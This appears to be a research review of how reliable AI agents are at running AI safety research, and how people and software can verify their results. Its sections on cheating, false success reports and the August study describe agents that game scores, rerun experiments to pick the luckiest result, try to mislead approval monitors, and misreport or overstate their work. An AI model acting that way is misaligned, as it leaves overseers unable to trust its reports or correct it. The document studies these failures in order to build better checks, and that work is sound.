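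To check whether the models' ideas were new, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5 compare 540 final submissions with the published literature, and it found no new components. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. Of the human experts' submissions, 72 percent were also combinations and none were inventions, so the tasks may not have called for new ideas.

The score was hidden in four of the tasks. The Researcher knew that a hidden test existed but not how it worked, which is closer to real research. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop could be chance. The lower figure is also unfair to the model because the experts could see the score. But the tasks suit models in ways safety research often doesn't, because scoring usually took less than ten minutes and gave nearly the same answer each time.

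### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score. They call their method a shadow evaluation, because an agent works on the same question as a group of human researchers without seeing the group's paper. They used two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. One was about describing and controlling the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data has changed from the expected data.

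Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 in credits for its own use, plus GPU time for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, to add 24 hours to the five-day deadline, and to ask for a more readable draft. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand. Most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and the group's median estimate of the chance that the agents would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent.

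Both papers fell far short. The original authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1. They were impressed by the literature reviews, and both said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents went wrong in how they pursued those hypotheses, and Kirgis and colleagues list five failures.

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what is publishable | Presented negative results from small or artificial datasets as substantial findings |
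| Uncreative responses to a flawed design | Added caveats and narrowed their claims when reviewers criticized the design |
| Failure to back out of dead ends | Dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, then never changed approach fundamentally |
| Poor sense of time and money | Settled on a method after 5 hours where one agent had planned 42, and left more than half their credits unspent |
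| Drifting from instructions | Wrote papers that ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine |

The agents could also ask for reviews from other AI systems, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the same problems as the human experts did. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the graders, called the personas paper "dense and heavily hedged", and the AI reviewer complained of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". But the AI reviews mixed fatal problems with many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. One outside AI tool was much more lenient than the rest, and both agents cited its praise in their final reports.

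This agreement doesn't show that AI reviewers can recognize good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

To check that the results didn't depend on one model, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. Nearly all the same failures appeared. The evidence is still only five runs on two questions, and two of those runs were pilots with the model's extended reasoning turned off. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Most of the AI reviewers, which had no competing papers of their own, also judged the work to be below the standard for publication.

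### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. The standard of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

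On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. The method slowed training, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. The model apparently achieved this gain by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores, so luck made their methods look better than they were. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new.

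By the time Epoch AI finished the test, developers had released models that had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments, although the method works. Even with the right idea, the model still had to judge whether early failures came from the idea or from its own implementation. The test covers a single invention, and others might be easier or harder to rediscover.

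### When a score settles the question

Models do well on questions that a measurement can answer. In TasteVal, the Researcher doesn't have to judge whether an experiment worked, because it gets a reliable score within minutes. It can try a sensible variation on a known method, keep it if the score improves, and try again. The studies in which Anthropic's agents matched or beat human researchers had the same structure, including the comparison in which agents did as well without human ideas as with them. Anthropic's test of whether Claude could pick a better next step also used problems where the outcome showed which step had helped.

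InnovationEval complicates this because it also had a score. But the score was so noisy that luck could look like progress, and good results probably required more than refining known methods. A score is therefore most useful when it is reliable and small improvements lead toward the goal. When either condition fails, somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, which the models did badly.

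In several of these cases the model already had the information it needed. The shadow agents received reviews that described the faults in their papers. Sol and Fable 5 recognized that their reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5.1 could have measured the noise in its TasteVal runs with a few more hours of GPU time. Better fault detection would not have fixed these failures, because the models carried on anyway. In TASTE, by contrast, the models seemed unable to tell which proposal people would prefer.

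For the sycophancy study, this suggests that the researcher should keep making some decisions after the first six hours rather than leave everything to the agent. Once she has fixed the sycophancy rate S and a held-out set of questions, she could let an agent choose which training methods to try and in what order, but she should still decide whether S measures the right thing. She could also ask a model to criticize her plan, and it might well point out that trivia questions don't cover flattery about essays. But that criticism might be fourteenth in a list of twenty, and she would have to recognize that it matters most.

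### Whether newer models are closing the gap

These results may instead describe models that developers have already replaced, and judgment may be improving along with everything else. The best evidence for this is the three-month doubling in TasteVal. Opus 5 was also about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score visible and about nine times as efficient with it hidden, so on those four tasks models improved about as fast when they had to build their own measure of progress. On TASTE, the only model that clearly gained from thinking longer also had the highest score.

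METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to speed up a training script using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. But running time is easy to measure, so the result mostly confirms that models are improving quickly at work that can be measured this directly. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the abilities relevant to AI research as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

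Models are improving more slowly at predicting an experiment's score before anyone runs it, which would save computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested this ability and found that models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. At the current rate, they will close 90 percent of it around October 2030. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

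Forecasts depend heavily on which trend continues. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the share of simulations in which better research taste alone makes progress speed up indefinitely rose from 51 to 88 percent. To get the 88 percent figure, they had to assume that models improve as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments, and TasteVal doesn't measure how well they choose problems.

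Repeating the tests with new models would help settle this, but each test would need changes. TASTE is too small to detect moderate progress. Telling a model that scores 60 percent from one that scores 70 would take about 350 pairs per model if each model judged different pairs. The existing 92 pairs took roughly 90 hours of researchers' time, with four people spending two and a half hours on each set of five questions. Measuring models' judgment this way uses the scarce human judgment that the models are supposed to replace. A more informative version would also carry out a sample of the proposals, including some that the researchers disliked, to find out how often the researchers' preferences predict useful results.

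For a fair comparison with models in TasteVal, experts would also have to work with the score hidden. A repeat of the shadow evaluations could mix strong human papers with the agents' papers to test whether AI reviewers accept good work as well as reject bad work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models. The clearest sign of progress would be an agent that reads a damaging review on the second day, abandons its design and starts again with a better one.

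Epoch AI plans to repeat InnovationEval, and each round will need a good human invention too recent for the models to have seen. SDPO was a fair test for Fable 5 but not for Fable 5.1, which had probably already seen it. If models begin to match such inventions and also report accurately when they fail, the researcher could let them do more of the scoping. If they improve only on tasks with quick, reliable scores, she would get faster answers to the questions she already knows how to measure.

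## The errors in agent-run research and how well reviewers catch them

The break-even rule for delegating an experiment relied on guesses that an agent's result is sound half the time and that five hours of checking catches 40 percent of flaws. Researchers have measured parts of both, though mostly outside safety work. Error rates and reviewers' chances of noticing an error both vary widely with the kind of error.

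### Cheating and false reports of success

Reward hacking means raising the score on a task without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Some agents did this in Anthropic's April study of weak-to-strong supervision. On math problems, one agent found a pattern in the answers that let it ignore the weak teacher, and on a coding task another obtained the correct answers directly instead of predicting them. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. It did not report how often agents did this, but concluded that people need to inspect agents' methods as well as their results.

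In the August study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before training and reject any that used forbidden data. After each run, a monitor searched the records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the model that approved proposals. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported result.

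The true rate is probably higher, because 2.4 percent covers only the cheating the monitor caught. If it caught half, the rate would be 4.9 percent. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Cheating is much more common when an agent can't succeed honestly. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples, according to developers' figures cited in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Both developers have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date. Safety researchers create a similar situation whenever they ask an agent to make a method work and the method doesn't.

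Agents also report success after failing tasks that can be done. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite FrontierChallenge, a 2026 benchmark of 97 scientific workflows, on which the best systems finished 20. Three quarters of the failed runs by the ten models tested in Claude Code ended with a message that the work was complete.

Newer models fail less often. On Terminal-Bench Science, another set of tasks from real research, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percent and GPT-6 Astra 65 percent. Suppose both reported success on three quarters of the tasks they failed. Out of 100 tasks, Opus 4.8 would report about 78 successes, 87 percent of them false, and Astra would report about 91, 29 percent of them false. A success report from Astra would be much more likely to be true, even though both models misreported failures at the same rate.

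### Papers that don't match their code

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers that five automated research systems had written about computer-systems problems, such as moving data between cloud regions at low cost. They reran the submitted code to see whether it gave the reported score, and looked up every reference in academic databases. They also had several language models judge whether the method section matched the code. People then checked every score and reference that failed.

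Meng and colleagues work at Google and designed one of the five systems, ScientistOne, to pass this kind of audit, which it nearly always did. The other four did much worse. Their reported scores could be reproduced in only 30 of 48 papers, and 66 of their 778 references were invented. The method section matched the code in only 20 of 45 papers from three of these systems, and the team advises leaving the fourth out of that comparison because its design didn't suit the benchmark. One paper reported a score of 25.39 for code that scored 22.79, because the writing agent had taken the better number from another version. Another paper treated higher values of a metric as better when lower was better, so the worst result looked like the best.

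All five systems ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A later system from the same group, *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and made fewer of these errors. Its agents took 107 problems from published machine learning papers, tried to beat each paper's method, and then wrote up the result. They succeeded on 86. An audit of 50 of the agents' papers reproduced every score and found that only 19 of 1,840 references were invented, but in 11 papers the method section didn't match the code. After other agents repaired the papers, all 49 that remained passed the same checks. The repairs targeted those checks, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

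Rerunning an agent's code can't reveal that the report describes the code incorrectly. In the sycophancy study, the agent's script might drop the hardest training conversations while its report describes training on all of them. A rerun would give 22 percent again, but a colleague who rebuilt the method from the report would train on all the conversations and so test a different method.

Agents also tend to overstate real results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a paper, written almost entirely by agents, that a 2025 conference for AI-run research accepted after a code audit. People still had to tone down the paper's overoptimistic claims. The agents in the shadow evaluations presented negative results from small datasets as substantial findings, and the models in Epoch AI's test reported the best of several nearly identical runs. Nobody has measured how common this is across agent-run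 research, partly because reviewers would disagree about what counts as overstatement.

### How much people catch

In controlled trials, peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had put into manuscripts, and training the reviewers helped little, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. If each reviewer finds 30 percent and they work independently, three reviewers will together find about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). The trials come mostly from medical journals, where reviewers usually see a manuscript and no code. A safety researcher who spends five hours on the code and raw answers might do better, so the 40 percent guess is plausible but generous.

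Reading the code doesn't always catch errors either. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that was supposed to clear the coding agent's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Several human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. Even after users complained, Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the problem.

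Good writing can hide weak research. Meng and colleagues had an AI reviewer score the 75 papers from 1 to 4 on several qualities. Each system's papers averaged between 2.5 and 3.1 for clarity, but only between 1.1 and 2.3 for soundness. A person who takes clear prose as a sign of careful work will trust these papers too much. But people can catch the problems when they look closely. In a 2026 benchmark that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in manuscripts that had passed automated review.

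Reviewers are also likely to check each report less closely as the number of reports grows. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that an outsider can't tell from a signature whether anyone did the review, and that reviewers whose careers depended on volume would approve more than they could read. At the software company He and colleagues studied, people commented on a smaller share of pull requests as the number grew, which is consistent with this. Neither source measures fatigue directly, and no published trial appears to have tested whether a researcher catches fewer errors in the tenth agent-written report of the day than in the first.

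### AI reviewers and paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the best result for AI reviewers so far. The study used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics well to comment on colleagues' drafts before journal submission. The 134 human reviews were unusually good, and 88 percent of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

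Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the instructions the human reviewers had received and once with custom instructions and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, then compared the AI and human reviews. It first listed the topics that mattered for each paper, so that comments on figures wouldn't affect the comparison for a paper without figures. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample. The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every measure. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often.

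A low rate of incorrect claims means few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many of a paper's real faults the review missed, and nobody had a complete list of those faults. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers. Their reviewers worked on drafts by academics, and Claude saw only the manuscript, so it could not have seen the mismatches that Meng and colleagues found.

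AI reviewers differ a lot in how they balance false alarms against missed faults. In a comparison by Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), expert scientists judged every criticism that AI reviewers made of 78 papers. CMU's own tool made 4.7 criticisms per paper, of which 95.5 percent held up. Stanford Agentic Reviewer made 11.1, of which 59.8 percent held up. The CMU tool therefore gave about 4.5 good criticisms per paper, while Stanford's gave 6.6 good ones and 4.5 bad ones. The shorter list suits a researcher with little time, but the longer one may be better for an important safety result, where missing a fault would be worse than spending an hour on bad criticisms.

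Anthropic estimates that automated code review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, all of which engineers had let through. For example, if people catch 60 of every 100 bugs and the model catches a third of the rest, together they catch about 73. But Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. It also presents the bugs as engineers' mistakes, so the estimate may not apply to code that Claude wrote.

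AI reviewers do best when they can see the evidence directly. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which automated verifiers with access to the logs found nearly all the execution failures that experimenters had inserted. The verifiers found fewer of the inconsistencies between a paper and its code. In another study, agents that reviewed students' data analyses reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

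### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a copy of the agent that wrote the sycophancy grader might well approve how the grader handles polite disagreement. Adding more copies as reviewers would help little.

Guneet Kohli measured how much a panel of nine AI judges gains from its size, as Gusev and Bernal Neira report. The judges' errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth when the average correlation between their errors is *r*:

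independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes when the correlation between their errors, *r*, is about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 votes. A researcher therefore gains more from adding a check that fails differently, such as a model from another developer, a rerun of the code or a person, than from adding more similar judges.

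Majority voting among reviewers is good at reducing false alarms, but it discards warnings that only a minority give. In Meng and colleagues' audit, five AI judges examined each paper's code for exploits of the scoring system, and a paper failed if at least three objected. One paper passed because only two judges objected to its exploit, though the audit had caught the same exploit in another system's paper. If each judge independently has a 40 percent chance of spotting such an exploit, a majority will spot it only 32 percent of the time, less often than a single judge, while at least one will spot it 92 percent of the time.

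Gusev and Bernal Neira tried to reduce shared blind spots in their own experiment. They gave swarms of agents a topic or a whole field, with no scientific ideas, and told them to keep making progress. A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and agents running one company's models checked work produced by the other company's models. Within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents had written about 1,700 pages, which the researchers group into 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programs.

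Agents found and corrected every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of, including some major ones, before a person looked at the work. The two found no major scientific error in the part they checked themselves. But they haven't reviewed most of the work as carefully as a journal would, and they expect that to take months. Since they didn't independently review the same material as the fresh agents, nobody knows what those agents missed.

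Some evidence suggests that a model can catch its own kind of mistake. In the shadow evaluations, a copy of the author model did so. Anthropic also tested its reviewer on the change that had made Claude forgetful, and with access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. The bug is a single case, and both results concern faults that a reader could recognize given the right material. A fresh copy can notice what the author overlooked, but this doesn't help when both hold the same mistaken belief. To measure that risk, researchers would need to give the same flawed agent-run studies to reviewers from the author's model family and from others, and compare what each group missed.

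### Finding faults and judging worth

A study can be free of errors and still not be worth doing. AI reviewers have a reasonable record of predicting which papers a conference will accept, which is one rough measure of worth. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* describes an automated reviewer that combines five AI reviews into one decision. It predicted acceptances at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with 69 percent balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, where guessing would score 50 percent). Human reviewers scored 66 percent in a comparable study. Sakana AI, which built the reviewer, says it did about as well on papers published after the model was trained. But matching human reviewers is a low standard, because they often disagree.

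Acceptance scores also become less informative when agents revise their papers to raise those scores. In ScientistTwo, an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer criticized each draft, and agents ran extra experiments and rewrote the paper in response. Nam and colleagues also had Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the revisions, judge the papers afterward. The table covers the 49 successful problems from ICML 2026 spotlight papers, a select group of the accepted papers.

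| Papers | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' first drafts | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| After one round of revision | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| After two rounds | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| Human spotlight papers (64) | 79.7% | 96.9% |

The first round of revision raised both reviewers' scores by a lot, so the agents probably fixed real weaknesses. The second round raised only ScholarPeer's score. The outside reviewer accepted 34 of the 49 papers, down from 36, a difference small enough to be chance. After two rounds, ScholarPeer accepted more of the agents' papers than of the human ones, while the outside reviewer strongly favored the human papers. Someone who saw only ScholarPeer's verdicts would conclude that the agents had overtaken the best human researchers.

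According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, nine human reviewers read 33 of the 86 papers and judged them to be on a par with accepted human papers. That is better evidence of the papers' quality than either AI score, but it comes from the system's builders, and only AI reviewers assessed the other 53.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of submissions to ICLR and *Nature Communications*, recommends that people keep authority over consequential decisions. The case for this is stronger in safety research, where accepting a wrong result can do far more harm.

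### Which checks a researcher can hand over

In the sycophancy study, the researcher could already use models to check for overlap between the test questions and the training conversations, rerun the scripts, check the references and compare the report with the code. A model that reports one of these problems can point to the relevant line or question, so she can confirm it in minutes. She should use at least one reviewer from a different developer than the agent's, give it the code and logs as well as the report, and look into an objection even if only one reviewer raises it.

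A model can also suggest other explanations for the drop from 38 to 22 percent, but the evidence on interpretation is weaker, so the researcher shouldn't be reassured if it finds none. She still needs to read a sample of the graded answers, because the agent and its reviewers may share a mistaken idea of what counts as agreement. She should also choose the measure and decide what to do with the result herself.

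A researcher can't tell from AI reviewers' objections how many errors they miss. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend that experts check a random sample of the results the reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the models change. The sample has to include results that look unremarkable, since the researcher would otherwise never open them.

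## Records and fixed rules that let a person trace a result

Suppose two agents give the sycophancy researcher identical reports, with three control models, three treated models and a drop from 38 to 22 percent. The first agent trained six models and reported all of them. The second trained nine treated models, reported the three with the lowest rates, and changed how the grader counted polite disagreement after seeing early results. Every number in both reports is correct, and she can't tell the reports apart by reading them or rerunning the submitted code, because the second agent left out the other six treated models and the change to the grader.

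Waks and Glocker (2026) give a general version of this argument in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*. Suppose a finished study lacks one file, such as the scores on a second test. If the plan approved before the runs began required that file, the study's claim has no support. If the file was optional, the claim may be fine. A reviewer who has only the finished study sees the same thing in both cases, so she cannot give the right verdict in both, however skilled she is. She also needs to know what the plan required.

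Waks and Glocker list six ways a study can drift from its plan without anyone intending to deceive. The examples here are from the sycophancy study.

| Kind of drift | Example |
|---|---|
| The plan has a gap | It doesn't cover refusals, and the agent picks a rule after seeing the answers |
| A different study runs | The researcher approves one settings file and the agent runs a later edit |
| A technical change affects the science | The agent processes fewer examples per training step to save memory, which changes how the model learns |
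| Failures disappear | A treated run that crashed drops out of the average |
| The claim grows | A result about trivia becomes "this method reduces sycophancy" |
| Nobody can rebuild the study | The reason for a key choice exists only in a chat that nobody saved |

### Study contracts

Waks and Glocker propose a study contract, a plan that a person approves before the work starts and that software then compares with what the agent ran. The contract fixes the question, the broadest claim the study may support, the exact data, the groups to compare, the measures and the rules for deciding between outcomes. It also lists every run the study should contain, the evidence each claim needs, who gave approval, and which changes the agent may make without asking again.

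The list of runs would have exposed the second agent. If a contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record must account for all 24. A retry counts as another attempt at the same run, so an agent can't hide a failure by starting again.

The rules on changes keep the contract from being too rigid. The researcher could let the agent restart crashed runs, or drop a training method that does badly on a small trial if the contract defines "badly" in advance. Any other change needs a new approval, or the result gets a lower status, such as exploratory. Only the rules on retries work in the current software. Waks and Glocker have specified the rest but not built it.

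Researchers tested fault detection on eight pairs of study packages they had written, each with one sound package and one containing a deliberate fault. A simple program that could compare the approved plan with the executed study found all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed each package without the plan and were told to abstain if they lacked the evidence to decide. The models never declared a faulty package sound. In 144 reviews of faulty packages, they flagged a problem in 104, abstained in 32 and failed to give a usable answer in 8.

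The models detected contradictions in the package far more often than omissions. When the package contradicted itself, for example by claiming that a result held at other sites when all the evidence came from one, 16 to 18 of the 18 models detected the problem. Only two detected that the study hadn't declared how it split its data, and only one detected that a required results file was missing.

This pattern fits the argument, but the program's perfect score is weak evidence for contracts because the program had the right rule for each fault, while the models had to look for anything that might be wrong. A fair comparison would give the models the plan too, and Waks and Glocker haven't run one. The absent items suggest what the sycophancy researcher should write down in advance, because a reviewer is unlikely to notice that something is missing if she doesn't know to expect it.

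### How the August study froze its plans

Chen and colleagues built a system like this for their August study of ten alignment failures. Their agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so the researchers wanted each method to come with a document that a person could read and trust. They put every method through the same steps.

1. Before training anything, the agent wrote a "mini-paper" with no results in it. It covered the motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data, the settings, and declarations about the use of other models and benchmark data.
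2. The system froze the text under a permanent identifier and later published the same text alongside the score, so the agent couldn't invent a new reason for the method after seeing how well it did.
3. A monitor running Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and checked it against three rules: no training data copied from the agent or another frontier model, no benchmark data, and no larger model writing the training examples.
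4. Another monitor compared the mini-paper with the code. It rejected the method if the code did something materially different, or if the paper omitted a detail that a reader would need to repeat the run.
5. Approval applied only to that exact code. If the agent edited it, the agent had to apply again, and the program that scored models refused any that lacked approval.
6. The agent handed over a trained model and received only overall scores. The hidden test data belonged to a different user account on the computer, which the agent's account had no permission to read.

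One sample mini-paper describes a method for reducing sycophancy. A small model answers a question, and a simulated user replies, "Are you sure? I think it is …". The model then writes one continuation that keeps its answer and one that gives in, and is trained to prefer the first. The mini-paper specifies the model, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so a reader can learn what the agent meant to do without reading the code. How far the reader can trust this description depends on how well the second monitor works.

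Comparing the paper with the code is meant to catch the mismatches that Meng and colleagues often found in agent-written papers. The file permissions are the strongest protection, because an agent might persuade a monitor that a forbidden method is allowed, but it would have to break the computer's security to get past a permission setting.

Some agents tried to persuade the monitors. One planned to describe its data as "genuinely generic" even though it had based the data on a benchmark's format. The monitor that enforced the rules ran on the same model as the agents, so they may have shared blind spots.

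The most common form of cheating was rerunning a method in the hope of a luckier score, which the frozen plans did not prevent. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The mini-paper was accurate each time and the code hadn't changed, so neither monitor had grounds to object. A list of permitted runs, as in a study contract, would have let the August team catch this before the score came back rather than afterward.

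Freezing each plan also doesn't stop anyone from choosing the best of 150 plans. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, dyb summarizes a working paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres on this problem. According to the summary, when tests cost almost nothing, researchers should commit in advance to everything they will try, and auditors should examine the complete record instead of just the selected result. The August team kept such a record, with every score on a leaderboard and a copy of the code beside each result.

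### What a provenance record has to hold

Provenance is the record that links a reported number to the exact code, data, settings and run that produced it. For the sycophancy study, it would need to contain:

- the version of the code, including any edits the agent hadn't yet saved to the shared copy
- the training conversations and test questions, each with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file
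- the settings, including the grader's instructions and which version of which model did the grading
- the random seed of every training run
- every run, including those that crashed, stopped early or gave a disappointing result, with the reason for leaving any of them out
- the path from raw output to reported number, meaning the models' answers, the grader's labels, the script that counted them and the file where the count ended up

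Studies most often lose the record of how raw data became the final dataset. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on an Institute for Replication project in which 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from the journal *Psychological Science*. The teams could fully reproduce 58 percent of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28 percent when they started from the raw data. Running the final analysis was usually easy, but teams struggled to reconstruct which records the original researchers had dropped and how they had built their variables. In the sycophancy study, the equivalent steps are those that turn 10,500 raw answers into a rate of 22 percent.

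Automated research systems often don't release enough for a person to trace a result. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues could examine, 83 percent released their code, but only 38 percent released the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Human researchers aren't much better. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI agent inspect 100 randomly chosen papers from a leading AI conference. Although 87 released code, the agent found the code behind every result it traced in only 8. The agent may have overlooked some code, but eleven researchers who reviewed 120 of the specific problems it reported judged only 1.7 percent of them incorrect.

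### Tracing the 22 percent

Suppose the agent's report gives the treated models' average sycophancy rate as 22 percent and links that number to a results file with one row for each of the three models. The file records that each model answered 400 neutral questions correctly, then switched to the user's wrong answer on 84, 88 or 92 of them. The rates are 21, 22 and 23 percent, so the average is right.

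The researcher follows the second row to that model's graded answers. She reads 20 of the 88 that the grader labeled as switches and 20 of the 312 labeled as holding firm. The labels look right, and the grader's instructions are the version she approved. The same row links to the saved copy of the model and the training run that produced it. That run used seed 2, trained on the approved conversations and finished all its training steps.

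Then she opens the list of runs and finds seven, though the plan called for six. The extra run is a fourth treated model, which switched on 136 of 400 questions, or 34 percent. The agent left it out with the note "unstable training". Including it raises the treated average from 22 to 25 percent, so the drop from 38 percent is 13 points instead of 16. The agent may have been right to exclude the run, but her plan had no rule for excluding runs, so the decision is hers. Tracing the result might take her half an hour, and nothing in the report or the submitted code would have led her to the seventh run.

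Without these links, she might search the agent's files for "0.22", find it, and stop there. This is a poor test, because the number may belong to a different result. For *Into the Unknown*, nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers to fifteen recent scientific papers, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an AI judge's integrity check. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, then checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A search for the value alone would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers. In one paper, a model's reported result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

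Most of the errors were in attribution, and a minority were invented numbers. Better record-keeping can correct an agent that copies numbers from the wrong row, but an agent that invents numbers can't be trusted to keep the records either.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that traces a paper's numbers to result files when an agent hasn't recorded the links. For each number, it finds matching values in the files and scores each match by how many words around the number also appear in the value's labels. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly wrong numbers, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the original number only if its score is high enough and higher than the score of every wrong number.

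Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certificates they checked. But the program certified only about 23 percent of claims, and people could trace most of the rest. In a paper with 100 numbers, it would certify about 23, and perhaps two of those would be wrong. Judging by the two samples, between 44 and 55 of the other 77 would be sound. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number, not to reject it. When Claude Opus 5.5 did the same job, it confirmed more of the traceable numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

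### Software that blocks unsupported claims

Ruiying Chen's *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a system with two gates, meant to reject claims that have no record behind them. Before a task starts, three AI agents review a list of what will count as proof: a run identifier, the measures and the files the run must produce. They reject the list if it contains placeholders. After the task, a program looks up the run in MLflow, a common tool for logging machine learning experiments, and checks that the run exists, that it finished and that the files are there.

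Chen tried this on eight short tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now two years out of date. With prompts alone, the agents reported success on all eight tasks but had logged no evidence for any of them. With only the second gate, two of the eight claims failed the check. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the first gate blocked the eighth. Running the tasks took 26 minutes with both gates and 24 with neither, an increase of about 8 percent.

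The fall in false claims from 100 percent to 25 and then to zero is less impressive than it looks. Logging was optional for the agents that had only prompts, so "false" meant that the log held no evidence, and some of those tasks may have succeeded. In the two failures with a single gate, that gate had already blocked the claims. Adding the other gate, which comes first, stopped doomed runs before they wasted computing time. The gates also check only that evidence exists, not whether it is good. In Chen's example of a valid list, any validation loss between 0 and 5 would pass, so a sycophancy study with a biased grader would get through both gates.

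Other proposals have less evidence behind them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a design by Yin and colleagues in which agents would log events and claims in a form that a program could compare with the finished paper, but nobody had built that program. Waks and Glocker say the benefit of their own contracts had not been measured. They also point to tools that make logs tamper-evident, but note that these tools protect a log from later changes without showing that the original entry was true.

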